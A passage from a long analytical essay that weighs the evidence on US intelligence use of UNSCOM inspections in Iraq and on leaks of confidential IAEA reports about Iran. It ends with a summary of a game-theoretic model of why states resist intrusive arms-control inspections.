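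But he received only some of them. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the intercepted material. Israel's decoding service, Unit 8200, had given UNSCOM complete transcripts. The NSA sent partial ones, and some UNSCOM officials believed that it also deliberately delayed them to hide how good the system was. Weiner reported in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (1999) that only a handful of Americans, British, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the eavesdropping system, which caused tension with the Russians, the Chinese and the French. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that letting those three in "would kill it".

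Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, why he did not accept that the takeover was for the inspectors' safety. He said the British had left because the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. Washington also insisted that the operator be a foreigner with an American security clearance, so UNSCOM asked Australia for a specialist, who arrived in Baghdad in July 1998. In early August the specialist told Ritter privately that he was handling a very large volume of data, that nobody told him whether any of it was useful, and that in his experience this was a massive intelligence collection operation that went beyond UNSCOM's job.

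Only Ritter has reported this conversation, and he had by then fallen out with everyone involved, but his account fits what else is known about the system. An operator working for UNSCOM would normally expect to hear whether his recordings were helping to find weapons. TIME's sources conceded that the devices recorded information that could be used to follow Saddam Hussein's guards and choose bombing targets, though a senior intelligence official said the information "helped us only moderately". Another asked whether they were supposed to put their fingers in their ears.

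It is hard to say whether the operation still counted as authorised collection after March 1998. Butler had approved it, and its stated purpose was still to find hidden weapons. But he could not see everything the devices collected or know which frequencies the NSA had added for its own reasons, so he had to trust the Americans about what the operation was doing. The January defence, that the United States had only kept a by-product, depends on the NSA having aimed the devices at UNSCOM's targets. Nobody outside the American government could check that, even though officials let UNSCOM look at some raw material at Fort Meade.

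US officials denied using intelligence gathered in connection with UNSCOM for American purposes until 7 January 1999, when they confirmed the monitoring, as Lippman and Gellman reported. They also disclosed many of the details that they had persuaded the Post to withhold the previous autumn on grounds of national security. The administration added that it had provided the equipment at UNSCOM's request, as UN resolutions called on states to do, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. One exasperated White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq", though no UNSCOM chairman would have described it that way.

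### Ritter's quarrel with Washington

Ritter was an awkward partner for American intelligence. During the Gulf War he had reported to his superiors that air strikes were destroying very few Iraqi Scud missiles, while General Schwarzkopf was announcing successes to the press. He later married a Russian who had worked as a government translator, and the Marines declined to renew his security clearance. UNSCOM hired him in September 1991 for three months to set up the unit that received and sorted information from governments, and he stayed seven years. Gellman told Frontline that Ekeus saw Ritter as a man with a thousand ideas, 800 of them bad, who needed controlling but was worth having for the other 200.

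One of the good operations began in late 1995, when Israel told Ritter that the Iraqis had thrown parts for long-range missiles into the Tigris near Baghdad. Local divers working for UNSCOM found dozens of Russian-made gyroscopes there. Ritter then planned to let another shipment of gyroscopes pass through Jordan so that he could track it into Iraq, but the CIA confiscated the gyroscopes, reportedly because it feared that Iraq might end up with them. The agency was also uneasy about how close Ritter was to Israeli intelligence. He concluded that it saw UNSCOM as a competitor.

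The terms of the 1998 takeover excluded Ritter from the operation he had proposed. The Post's sources attributed this to his marriage and to the fear that a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel would supply Saddam Hussein with propaganda. Ritter replied that Butler and the American government had approved everything he did with Israel. The precise allegation was not public, but if it concerned the U-2 film, his objection is fair, because Washington had agreed that UNSCOM could take the film to Israel.

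That summer Ritter planned a surprise inspection of the Ba'ath party headquarters in Baghdad. Butler postponed it when the Iraqis objected, and Ritter resigned in August. He told the Senate that the United States and the Security Council had stopped enforcing their own resolutions. David Kay, the former nuclear inspector, agreed. He told Frontline that the administration had called for aggressive inspections in public while privately urging UNSCOM to avoid a crisis. Butler said that some of Ritter's operations would not have worked and would have harmed UNSCOM politically.

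Ritter first complained that the United States was doing too little, and later charged that it had infiltrated and taken over UNSCOM. He told Frontline that he had meant to keep the intelligence operations secret, but changed his mind when the government let it be known that the FBI was investigating him for espionage. Butler said that most people in UNSCOM felt Ritter had broken faith with them. He also complained that Ritter gave four or five conflicting explanations of what went wrong, and that at least one rested on an invented event. In his book, Ritter wrote that Butler cancelled an inspection after meeting Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, in Bahrain. Butler said the meeting never took place.

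### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM also monitored Iraqi factories with cameras, so that it did not need to keep an inspector in each one. At first the cameras ran on batteries and recorded onto tape. UNSCOM staff had to drive to each site to change the batteries and collect the tapes, so the footage was old by the time anyone watched it. UNSCOM wanted live pictures, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relay towers to carry the signal to UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad.

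American technicians installed this equipment in 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's account of the Post's story. The relays did what UNSCOM had asked for, but the Post reported that the technicians who installed and maintained them were intelligence operatives who had built in antennas that could intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. They had also rigged some of UNSCOM's office space. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, summarising the same report, says at least two more technicians whom the American government lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras were CIA employees.

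The Iraqi army's microwave links were much harder to intercept than the security forces' radios. A walkie-talkie or car radio transmits in every direction, so anyone nearby with a scanner can pick up the signal. A microwave link uses a dish to send a narrow beam to another dish. Because the waves travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves, the dishes are usually a few tens of kilometres apart. A receiver off to the side of the beam picks up very little, and one beyond the horizon picks up almost nothing.

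Satellites can pick up some of a radio beam's energy that travels past the receiving dish, but they also pick up everything else in the area. A former NSA employee told Vest and Madsen that a satellite thousands of miles up has a huge footprint to sort through, and that a low-powered signal may not reach it at all. Listening from close by is much easier. UNSCOM's relays gave the Americans a reason to put radio equipment on masts inside Iraq and to send people to service it. A mast with a clear view of the next mast is also a good place to intercept other people's beams. No embassy or aircraft could have offered as much, and Iraq had to let the equipment stay.

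The intercepted traffic concerned infantry and armoured forces in the field. Gellman said on Frontline that most of what the United States learned had nothing to do with special weapons. UNSCOM received none of it. The interception cannot be defended as a by-product of authorised collection, because UNSCOM had authorised a video link, not the collection of army communications.

The Post's sources said nobody told UNSCOM. Ekeus was chairman when the relays were installed and Butler for most of the time they operated, and both denied knowing about the antennas. Kofi Annan denied it too, but his denial carries less weight because, as the United Nations had pointed out in January, UNSCOM reported to the Security Council and he had no operational oversight of it. It is less clear what Duelfer knew. Ritter told Frontline that he had once come across suspicious activity, apparently on behalf of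 the United States, and had taken it to Duelfer as the senior American. By his account, Duelfer said he could not talk about it and advised him to stop digging, because Ritter was getting into national security matters and might have a problem with the FBI. Ritter did not say what the activity was, so his account does not show that Duelfer knew about the antennas. If the account is accurate, though, UNSCOM's second-ranking official knew of something he felt he could not discuss within the UN body he served.

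American officials told Gellman that they had accepted the risk to international arms control, but others would suffer most if the operation went wrong. In the scanner operation, Ekeus and Butler knew that their inspectors were carrying equipment that could get them killed, and could weigh that danger against what UNSCOM would gain. In 1998 the danger was the official reason for changing the system. Anyone who serviced a relay station faced the same danger, including people who did not know what was inside it, and nobody responsible for them had a say.

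### How good the evidence is

There is little doubt about the scanner operation, because American officials confirmed it, Ekeus acknowledged it and Ritter, who disagreed with Washington about almost everything else, described the same arrangement. The details are less certain. Vest and Madsen compared the press accounts of the March 1998 equipment and found hardly any agreement. The New York Times reported that a single CIA spy set up one device, TIME that several DIA operatives planted bugs around Baghdad throughout 1998, and The Wall Street Journal that there was one device from the NSA. Vest and Madsen thought that a joint CIA and NSA unit called the Special Collection Service had probably done the work, but they were relying on what intelligence veterans found plausible. It is also unclear whether the bugs were removed. TIME reported that they left in the UN's baggage in December 1998,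 but the Post reported indications in January that the monitoring had continued.

The evidence for the antennas is much narrower. It all goes back to one investigation by Gellman, published in the Post on 2 March. CBS News and the Arms Control Association summarised that report, and Frontline's account came from Gellman himself. But he drew on documents and several unnamed officials, and the government had first resisted and then largely confirmed his January story about the scanners. It would also be strange for officials to invent a decision that embarrassed them and an account of how they had weighed the risks.

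David Leavy, a White House spokesman, said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM in breaking through Iraq's concealment, but he would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been informed. In January the administration had answered a similar story by confirming the operation and arguing that it was proper. It could hardly do so in March, because no account described the antennas as part of UNSCOM's work. Leavy's refusal to comment is only weak evidence for the story, since a government with nothing to hide might also decline to discuss intelligence methods.

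Ekeus, however, doubted that hidden antennas could have escaped the Iraqi technicians who kept dismantling the relay stations. He knew the stations and the Iraqis far better than any journalist did. But a relay station is full of radio parts and has antennas of its own, so an extra one would be easier to overlook there than almost anywhere else. American technicians were also very good at hiding equipment and, according to TIME, had built it into lamps, signposts and gutters. Ekeus's argument makes hidden antennas somewhat less likely, but it would count for more if anyone had shown that the Iraqis examined the American parts closely or knew what an unmodified set looked like.

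Ritter is a good witness to his own actions but a less reliable one to what others did behind his back. He told Vest and Madsen that, before he resigned, no American spies could have worked in Baghdad under UNSCOM's cover without his knowledge. Intelligence veterans told them that he probably would not have known. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he told Newsweek in October 2002, when war with Iraq was again in prospect, that CIA and MI6 officers had joined the inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces to find out where Saddam lived and sheltered. Both statements can be true if Ritter knew about the officers all along, but then his earlier accounts left out something important. In his book, he also writes that nine CIA officers were with an UNSCOM team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News noted that he did not offer proof for all his claims.

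| Claim | Standing | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic in 1996 and 1997 with the chairman's approval | Admitted | American officials, Ekeus, Ritter |
| The United States took over the interception in March 1998 and kept part of the material | Admitted | American officials |
| Only Butler and Duelfer received results | Well sourced | American and UN officials speaking to the Post |
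| CIA officers helped to plan inspections and served on teams | Well sourced in outline | Ritter; Butler on intelligence staff in general |
| The United States forced Britain and Israel out to gain control | Disputed | Ritter; American officials gave safety as the reason |
| American technicians hid antennas in the camera relays | One report, never officially confirmed or denied in 1999 | Unnamed officials and documents seen by the Post |
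| The Australian operator thought that the collection exceeded UNSCOM's mandate | One witness, at second hand | Ritter |
| CIA officers on a team may have organised the 1996 coup attempt | One witness, no proof | Ritter |

### How the two chairmen reacted

In January, when the story was still about the scanners, Butler told reporters in New York, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The administration confirmed the monitoring a day later. Butler evidently took spying to mean working for a purpose other than disarmament, and by that definition his denial was defensible. But an ordinary listener would have understood him to mean that UNSCOM had not helped to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards, when in fact it had. On 4 February he announced that he would not seek another term when his appointment ended in June.

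If the report about the antennas was true, he told Frontline, the operation was wrong because it endangered UNSCOM's ability to tell the world that its business was disarmament and that it would be fair. He said he had sometimes turned down ideas from Ritter and others because they came too close to a line that UNSCOM should not cross. Ekeus was harsher, calling the operation a fatal lack of judgement by those who had ordered it and hoping that nobody would repeat it. This seems inconsistent with his doubt that the antennas existed, but he may have been judging the operation as Frontline described it.

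Kay was less surprised than either of them. He said he had always regarded working with intelligence services as "a bargain with the devil", because the longer they cooperated with UNSCOM, the more they would want to use the access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons. He still blamed Iraq for UNSCOM's troubles, and he thought Ritter's disclosures had helped to end the commission.

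When Butler was asked whether the CIA had overstepped its bounds, he listed what he had approved and what he had refused. He said he could not tell whether others had been "piggy-backing" on UNSCOM, "because I can't know what I don't know". Yet he had an American deputy, and he had accepted American equipment that he had no means of inspecting.

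## How confidential IAEA information gets out

The IAEA's most common breach of secrecy is the leaking of its quarterly reports on Iran. The agency sends these confidential reports to its member states, and reporters often quote from them the same day. The leaks are much easier to see than whatever American technicians had hidden in UNSCOM's equipment, which Richard Butler could not find out. Iranian officials connect the leaks with much more serious charges, that the agency's information has also reached Israel and that assassins and saboteurs have used it. Nobody disputes the leaks, but the other charges concern different people and need separate evidence.

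### Who may see what

IAEA staff are supposed to get safeguards information only if they need it for their work. An older safeguards text that later rules followed, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lets staff disclose confidential information only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised to have it. An inspector who has measured the uranium at a plant may not discuss it with a colleague in the agency's cancer programme or with officials from their own government. INFCIRC/153 also allows the Board of Governors to receive some of this information.

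Iran published an unusually full account of the later rules in a twenty-page complaint that Kazem Gharibabadi, its ambassador to the agency, sent to Director General Rafael Grossi in February 2021. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces it in full. Gharibabadi had every reason to pick the strictest passages, but he gave their sources, so others can check them. Under Staff Regulation 1.06, staff may not give any person or government unpublished information that they know through their position, unless their duties or the Director General allow it. They also may not use it for private advantage, and these duties continue after they leave. Departing staff must confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

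A state may ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency then needs that state's consent to declassify it. Reports to the Board usually carry the weaker marking "restricted", which limits distribution. A report on Iran can therefore draw on confidential files and still be available to hundreds of people. Iran objects to this practice, and Gharibabadi wanted the agency to mark every such report "confidential".

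The agency distributes Board reports through GovAtom, a website for governments. Gharibabadi wrote that more than 1,000 people had access to it, including some who had left their countries' missions but still had working accounts. The agency has more than 170 members, so that is only about six accounts each, but it means a leak could have come from any of more than 1,000 people. He also pointed out that INFCIRC/153 mentions the Board, whereas the agency sends the reports to all its members. This is probably the best legal point in his letter, although the agency could answer that the Board may decide who else reads its papers.

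### The rules of 1997

The agency tightened its confidentiality rules because it was about to learn much more about its members. Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors, and after 1991 the Secretariat, the agency's staff, wanted states to declare more and to open more places to inspection. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee to draft the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state could add to its existing safeguards agreement. Sixty-one states took part, and *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) records what they said about secrecy.

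Japan argued that stronger safeguards would bring the agency far more confidential information, and that the drafters had required "a stringent regime" for protecting it without providing any mechanism. It preferred the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality. Spain said the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, but it wanted the text to specify who would be responsible if there was a leak. Germany proposed that each member state treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. South Korea wanted a few states to form an independent commission to check on the inspectors. Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting inspectors who had left the agency, though Rosenthal and his colleagues thought it was using this to limit what states would have to declare.

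The Secretariat did not want such detail in the protocol, because it expected to keep improving its procedures. The committee agreed and left out the German and Korean proposals. Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain a stringent regime that covers the handling of information, the conditions of staff employment and the procedure after a breach. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The Secretariat and the Board would decide what to do about any breach.

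The Secretariat set out the regime for protecting confidential information in a paper for the Board, GOV/2897, in February 1997. The Board "generally endorsed" it in March but wanted it stronger and asked for expert advice, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). A group under Steven McIntosh of Australia discussed a supplement on 6 November, and eight days later the Secretariat sent the Board the resulting paper, GOV/2959. The Secretariat reported on the regime three more times by 2002.

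IAEA inspectors had started taking environmental samples at nuclear sites, which can reveal undeclared work. By the end of June 1997 they had sampled eight enrichment plants and 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians handle highly radioactive material. As a simple and sensible precaution, the agency's guidelines kept the samples anonymous during analysis, so that a laboratory would not learn whose plant it was examining. UNSCOM could hardly have hidden the origin of pieces of Iraqi missile warheads in the same way.

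However, almost all of this was aimed at the agency's own staff. In July 1996 the Secretariat said its two main concerns were the physical protection of information and leaks by serving or retired employees. The governments taking part did not propose penalties for governments. Of the suggestions that Rosenthal and colleagues list, only one, Brazil's call for action against "the person or persons involved" in a disclosure, was broad enough to cover a diplomat.

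### From Vienna to the news agencies

The agency circulated its report of 13 November 2026 to member states that Friday, before the Board's quarterly meeting, and the Associated Press and Reuters both had it the same day. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, the Los Angeles Times' reprint of the Associated Press story, quotes the report at length, including Iran's statement that talks on inspections could not resume under American threats and the agency's view that the gaps in its knowledge are "a matter of proliferation concern". The Associated Press had clearly seen the text itself rather than relying on a diplomat's summary.

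The story also gave the dates of the agency's September inspection at the Bushehr power plant and described a letter in which Iran had stressed the "confidentiality" of the agency's activities. The newspapers probably learned of the letter from a leaked confidential report.

Neither news agency named its source, but it was most likely a member state. Member states had just received the report, while IAEA staff had been working on it for longer. If staff were the usual source, more stories would probably appear before circulation, when only they have the text. The leaks that Iran complains about generally come between circulation and the Board's meeting. Gharibabadi himself wrote that the reports get out through GovAtom or through members with access to it. Diplomats also show reporters papers that the IAEA did not write. In June 2026 Reuters saw an American draft resolution on Iran that was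 circulating before a Board meeting, according to a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. This evidence is circumstantial and does not identify a government. Iran blames American and European pressure, which is plausible because the reports usually support the Western case against Iran, but every other member had the same report.

Confidential IAEA information has been getting out for at least twenty years. In September 2005 Iran complained that Western media always had the Director General's reports before the Board met, and it asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". In December 2020 Reuters obtained a report that Iran planned to install three more cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges in its underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) records Gharibabadi's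 protest. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reports that he then threatened legal action and said the reports were too detailed and the system for informing members was flawed.

In the 2021 letter, he proposed sending the reports only to the Board. Fewer people would see them, but the leaks would probably continue. The Board's 35 members have regularly included the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which have sponsored most of the resolutions against Iran. If Iran is right about who leaks the reports, the leakers would still receive them.

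### Agency staff and the Director General

There is much less evidence that the agency's own people are responsible. Gharibabadi's letter named only Olli Heinonen, a former Deputy Director General for safeguards. It asked for an investigation of "repeated complaints" against Heinonen and asked whether former officials could still get into GovAtom, but it gave no example of anything he had disclosed. Heinonen has often commented on Iran since he retired. He is free to discuss published reports, but the regulation forbids him to use what he remembers from confidential files. Readers usually cannot tell which of the two a retired official is drawing on, so a complaint needs to identify the statement and the file.

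Mahmoud Nabavian made a far more serious charge, that Grossi handed Iran's confidential reports to Israel. Even if Iranian intelligence did find IAEA reports in Israeli files, as he said, this would not implicate Grossi, because Israel is a member of the agency and receives Board reports just as Iran does. An inspector's notes, or drawings that Iran had given only to the agency, would be much better evidence. Iran should be able to recognise such papers and could publish harmless extracts, but Nabavian offered none.

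Grossi's one awkward public remark about a member's secrets concerned Israel. In June 2025 Iranian television announced that Iran had seized a large collection of Israeli nuclear documents. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that this "seems to refer" to Soreq, a research centre near Tel Aviv that the agency inspects. Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* called his remark the first acknowledgment of the theft outside Tehran, and added that the agency has a confidential system through which states report security incidents. If Grossi learned of the theft through that system, he disclosed something Israel had told the agency in confidence. He said he had seen press reports and had received no official communication, in which case he was probably guessing.

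### The papers that Iran obtained

The most detailed evidence of theft is against Iran. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and in 2022 Israel let The Wall Street Journal see some of them. According to the resulting article, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006 and wrote comments on them. The officials credited "intelligence methods" for getting the reports. They discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

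The agency had been investigating Iran's secret nuclear work since 2002 and was still doing so when the papers reached Iran. According to Iran International, a news outlet critical of the Iranian government, officials shared them with senior political, military and nuclear figures who were preparing misleading answers.

Six days after the Journal's report, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published eight files in English and Farsi, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022). The Algemeiner's *Israel Says Iran Stole Classified Docs From UN Atomic Agency* quotes a handwritten note that he attributed to Iran's then defence minister. In it, the minister warned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in the nuclear programme, that the agency would ask questions sooner or later and that they would need "a comprehensive cover story".

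Israel is an interested party and chose which pages to show. Bennett was also arguing that Iran was lying to the world "again right now" (Crisis Group, 2022). Still, forging these documents would have been risky, because the agency could easily compare them with its own reports. The details also go well beyond a bare accusation and include an account of how Iran used the papers.

The agency later made a similar charge itself. In a confidential report, it objected that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi called this "bad", according to *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The page is a copy of a Wikipedia article and a poor source, but it cites Reuters and Bloomberg for these points. The dispute became public through a leak of the report, which Bloomberg had obtained by early June 2025. Iran replied on 3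 June with a 19-page analysis that accused the inspectors of defamation.

The phrase "intelligence methods" could cover a burglary, a hacked computer, a bribed employee or a friendly diplomat with an account, so it is impossible to say whether outsiders stole the reports or an insider handed them over. Either way, the theft did a different kind of damage from the press leaks. Iran receives the Board's reports openly and learns little about its own plants from newspapers, but it presumably learned from the stolen papers what the agency knew and planned to ask. The confidentiality clause in INFCIRC/153 protects the state's secrets, but inspectors also need to withhold some of what they know from the state they are investigating.

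### Recruiting people inside

A government that wants more than the Board's reports could recruit an agency employee or give an inspector hidden equipment. It could also eavesdrop, as the United States reportedly did on the telephone of Mohamed ElBaradei, a former director general of the IAEA. UNSCOM's experience makes such attempts at the IAEA plausible, but there is little public evidence of them, and the strongest is the ambiguous phrase in the Iranian papers.

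The American reward offer of up to $20 million has given Iran a new reason to worry about recruitment. The Los Angeles Times story includes no reply from the agency to Iran's complaint about the offer, and no sign that Washington was aiming it at inspectors. Most people with information worth that much must be Iranians who work in the programme, but inspectors have also been inside the plants and know many of the people who ran them.

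Any inspector who claimed the money would violate Regulation 1.06, which forbids staff from using official information for private advantage, even after they retire. The agency can dismiss current employees but has little power over former ones. Germany's 1996 proposal would have helped, because a former inspector could have faced prosecution at home. It would have worked least well in the United States, whose government is offering the money.

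### Iran's allegations against the agency

Iran's most serious charge is that the agency gave Israel information that led to the killing of Iranian scientists. Kris Yotam's wiki repeats this as fact and lists six men, including Fakhrizadeh, who died in an attack near Tehran in 2020. It cites a news story about Grossi's remarks on Soreq, but Ynet's account of the same remarks does not mention the scientists. Neither Ynet nor JNS, which described the first documents that Iran published, reported a list of names or a message passing one on. Grossi's reported reply that day addressed only the stolen papers.

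Israel also did not need a leak to identify at least two of the men. In March 2007 the UN Security Council published a sanctions list that included Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, another of the six. According to Fakhrizadeh's entry, the agency had asked to interview him and Iran had refused. This does not clear the agency, since it shows that its questions can single out a person and that the answers are passed on. But in this case the Council released the information officially.

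The documents published in June 2025 were meant to prove collusion between Grossi and Israel. Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, promised thousands of pages, and on 12 June the outlet IranView24 released a first batch. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes two of them. One is a request from Israel's ambassador, Merav Zafary-Odiz, to meet Grossi about "recent developments". Grossi was then chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls on nuclear trade, and did not yet run the IAEA. Asking to meet him was an ordinary part of an ambassador's job.

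The other document is an exchange between Zafary-Odiz and someone at the University of Washington about joining a panel. IranView24 said that her correspondent, "Ali", represented the IAEA, but nobody has substantiated this. The JNS article comes from the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom and calls Iran's complaints a smear campaign, so its tone is not a reliable guide. But readers can judge the two documents without it, and even if both are genuine, they do not show the agency giving Israel anything. Iran had strong reasons to lead with its best material, since the Board declared it in breach of its obligations that same day. Khatib also said that some papers had been obtained through "infiltration", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that only the other side spies.

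According to Nabavian, guards found the microchips in inspectors' shoes during body searches at nuclear sites. The IFP News report included no reply from the IAEA and no independent confirmation by a reporter. It would be wrong to dismiss the claim, because American technicians reportedly put eavesdropping equipment into UNSCOM's relay stations. But some manufacturers put small radio tags in shoes to track stock, and these cannot record anything. An engineer could quickly tell whether Iran found such a tag or a listening device. If guards found the chips, Iran presumably has them, and it could show them to journalists or to a laboratory in a neutral country without revealing any secret of its own. Its failure to do so is a stronger reason to doubt the claim than the strangeness of the story.

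In September 2026 Iran said that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had exposed information later used to help sabotage its nuclear facilities. IRNA, the state news agency, reported the claim in *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), which gives no example, no evidence and no reply from the IAEA. Sabotage has certainly occurred at Natanz, where the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges around 2010 and an explosion cut the plant's power in April 2021.

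The explosion came four months after Reuters published the leaked report on Natanz, so it is the obvious case to test. The report listed the machines Iran intended to install and the plant where they would go. To cut off the power, somebody would have needed to know the electrical system, the guards' routines and probably a person who worked there. Board reports do not usually contain such details, but the agency's design files may contain some of them. The sabotage charge would therefore be much stronger if Iran could show that a design file had left Vienna.

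### How much the agency should publish

The main argument for secrecy is that the IAEA depends on what states agree to tell it. Iran has been bombed twice since June 2025, so it can no longer be accused of exaggerating when it says that details of its plants are dangerous. Other states have commercial reasons for secrecy. Germany, which shares centrifuge technology with Britain and the Netherlands, pressed in 1996 for protection against the spread of that technology. A detailed public report on an enrichment plant could also help a state build one in secret. The agency also needs to be able to investigate a suspicion without first making it public.

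But Iran takes this argument much too far. In the 2021 letter, Gharibabadi quoted a technical arrangement with Iran under which the IAEA may publish two things: a list of facilities that contain nuclear material, and the amounts and types of material in "effective kilograms". He objected to reports that gave amounts in grams.

The IAEA plans its inspections using a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, INFCIRC/153 defines it as the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. When the bombing began in June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, that is 440.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 159 effective kilograms. About 196 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at 90 percent would give the same figure, as would about 63 tonnes of reactor fuel at 5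 percent. A reader who had only a total in effective kilograms could not tell reactor fuel from material for several bombs.

The public needs to know the difference, because governments use these figures to argue for sanctions and war. If the agency published nothing, people would have to rely on what American, Israeli and Iranian officials chose to tell them. In early 2003 the agency openly told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, so the public could compare that finding with governments' mistaken claims. The agency has no force of its own, so publicly stating that a state has refused an inspection is one of the few ways it can put pressure on that state.

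Leaks are a poor way to release this information. Whoever supplies the report chooses the reporter and often the passage, and the first story appears before Iran has given its side. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, is right to complain about this, though in the remarks Sputnik reported he also makes a general charge of bias. But the Board often releases the reports after it meets, over Iran's objection that INFCIRC/153 requires Iran's consent. In those cases a leak only makes the report public a week or two early.

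The agency would do better to publish a short version of its report on the day it circulates the full one, giving the quantities, the enrichment levels, the inspections refused and Iran's comments. It should keep the layouts of plants, the names of staff and its unanswered questions in a separate paper for far fewer readers. But if Iran is right that publication requires its consent, it could veto the short version, which would give diplomats who think the public ought to know even more reason to leak.

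Gharibabadi's most useful proposal was a Confidentiality Commission to hear disputes about breaches, modelled on the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. South Korea had suggested something similar in 1996. The commission could ask Iran for the microchips, ask the agency for its records of who opened a file, and publish a finding without releasing the file. Iran would then have to produce its evidence or drop the charge, and the agency could no longer leave the question to its own Secretariat.

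## Whether spying made Iraq and Iran stop cooperating

Iraq and Iran both gave espionage as a reason for keeping inspectors out. Some of Iraq's charges were true, but spying may not have been why it refused to cooperate. Both governments also faced sanctions and bombing, and Iraq had spent years hiding weapons work. The order of events rules out some explanations, and for Iraq there are also captured tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his officials. No comparable records from Tehran are public for 2025 and 2026, so any conclusion about Iran must be more tentative.

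### Why a refusal need not mean guilt

Inspectors who check that a military base holds no banned weapons also learn how the base is laid out and guarded, which would help anyone planning an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They use it to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although doing so would save both sides a great deal of money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but they ask why states do not remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it likes.

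In their model, state A wants state B not to arm. In each period A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to start a secret weapons programme. A can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. The model treats these responses alike, because all of them are costly and all protect A's power relative to B's. Under a deal, A gives B a better share for as long as it detects no cheating. B will not cheat in secret if

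δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain by cheating. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, W is what an armed B could expect from a conflict, V is what B would get once A had caught it, and k is the cost of the programme. δ, a number below 1, discounts gains that come a period later. On the left, S is the value that A and B save by having a deal, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The model assumes that everyone can see a success. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, the probability that A discovers the cheating is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If better monitoring raises τ to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.91, and B can expect to lose much more by cheating.

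If A's own spies and satellites make τ high enough, the two states need no inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up, and the deal must also meet a second condition. What A could get by attacking an open B, plus what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, must not exceed the total value the two have to share. If it does, no division of that value keeps both states in the deal. Suppose A needs an 80 percent chance of detecting a programme, but inspections that gave it more than a 70 percent chance would also let it learn so much that it would rather attack. Then no level of inspection works. If A needed only a 60 percent chance, inspections that gave it a 60 to 70 percent chance would work.

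The main result is that A and B can always make a deal if this trade-off is absent, however strongly B is tempted, because B loses nothing by opening up as far as A needs. If the trade-off is severe, they may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. Coe and Vaynman assume that B would arm without a deal. B would honour a deal, but it would still have good reason to refuse the inspections that the deal requires.

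The evidence starts between the world wars. The naval powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspectors, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see them. They never agreed on armies or aircraft. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked, and Britain would not accept them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried that France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, might stop believing in it. These are internal papers, so they are good evidence of what British ministers feared.

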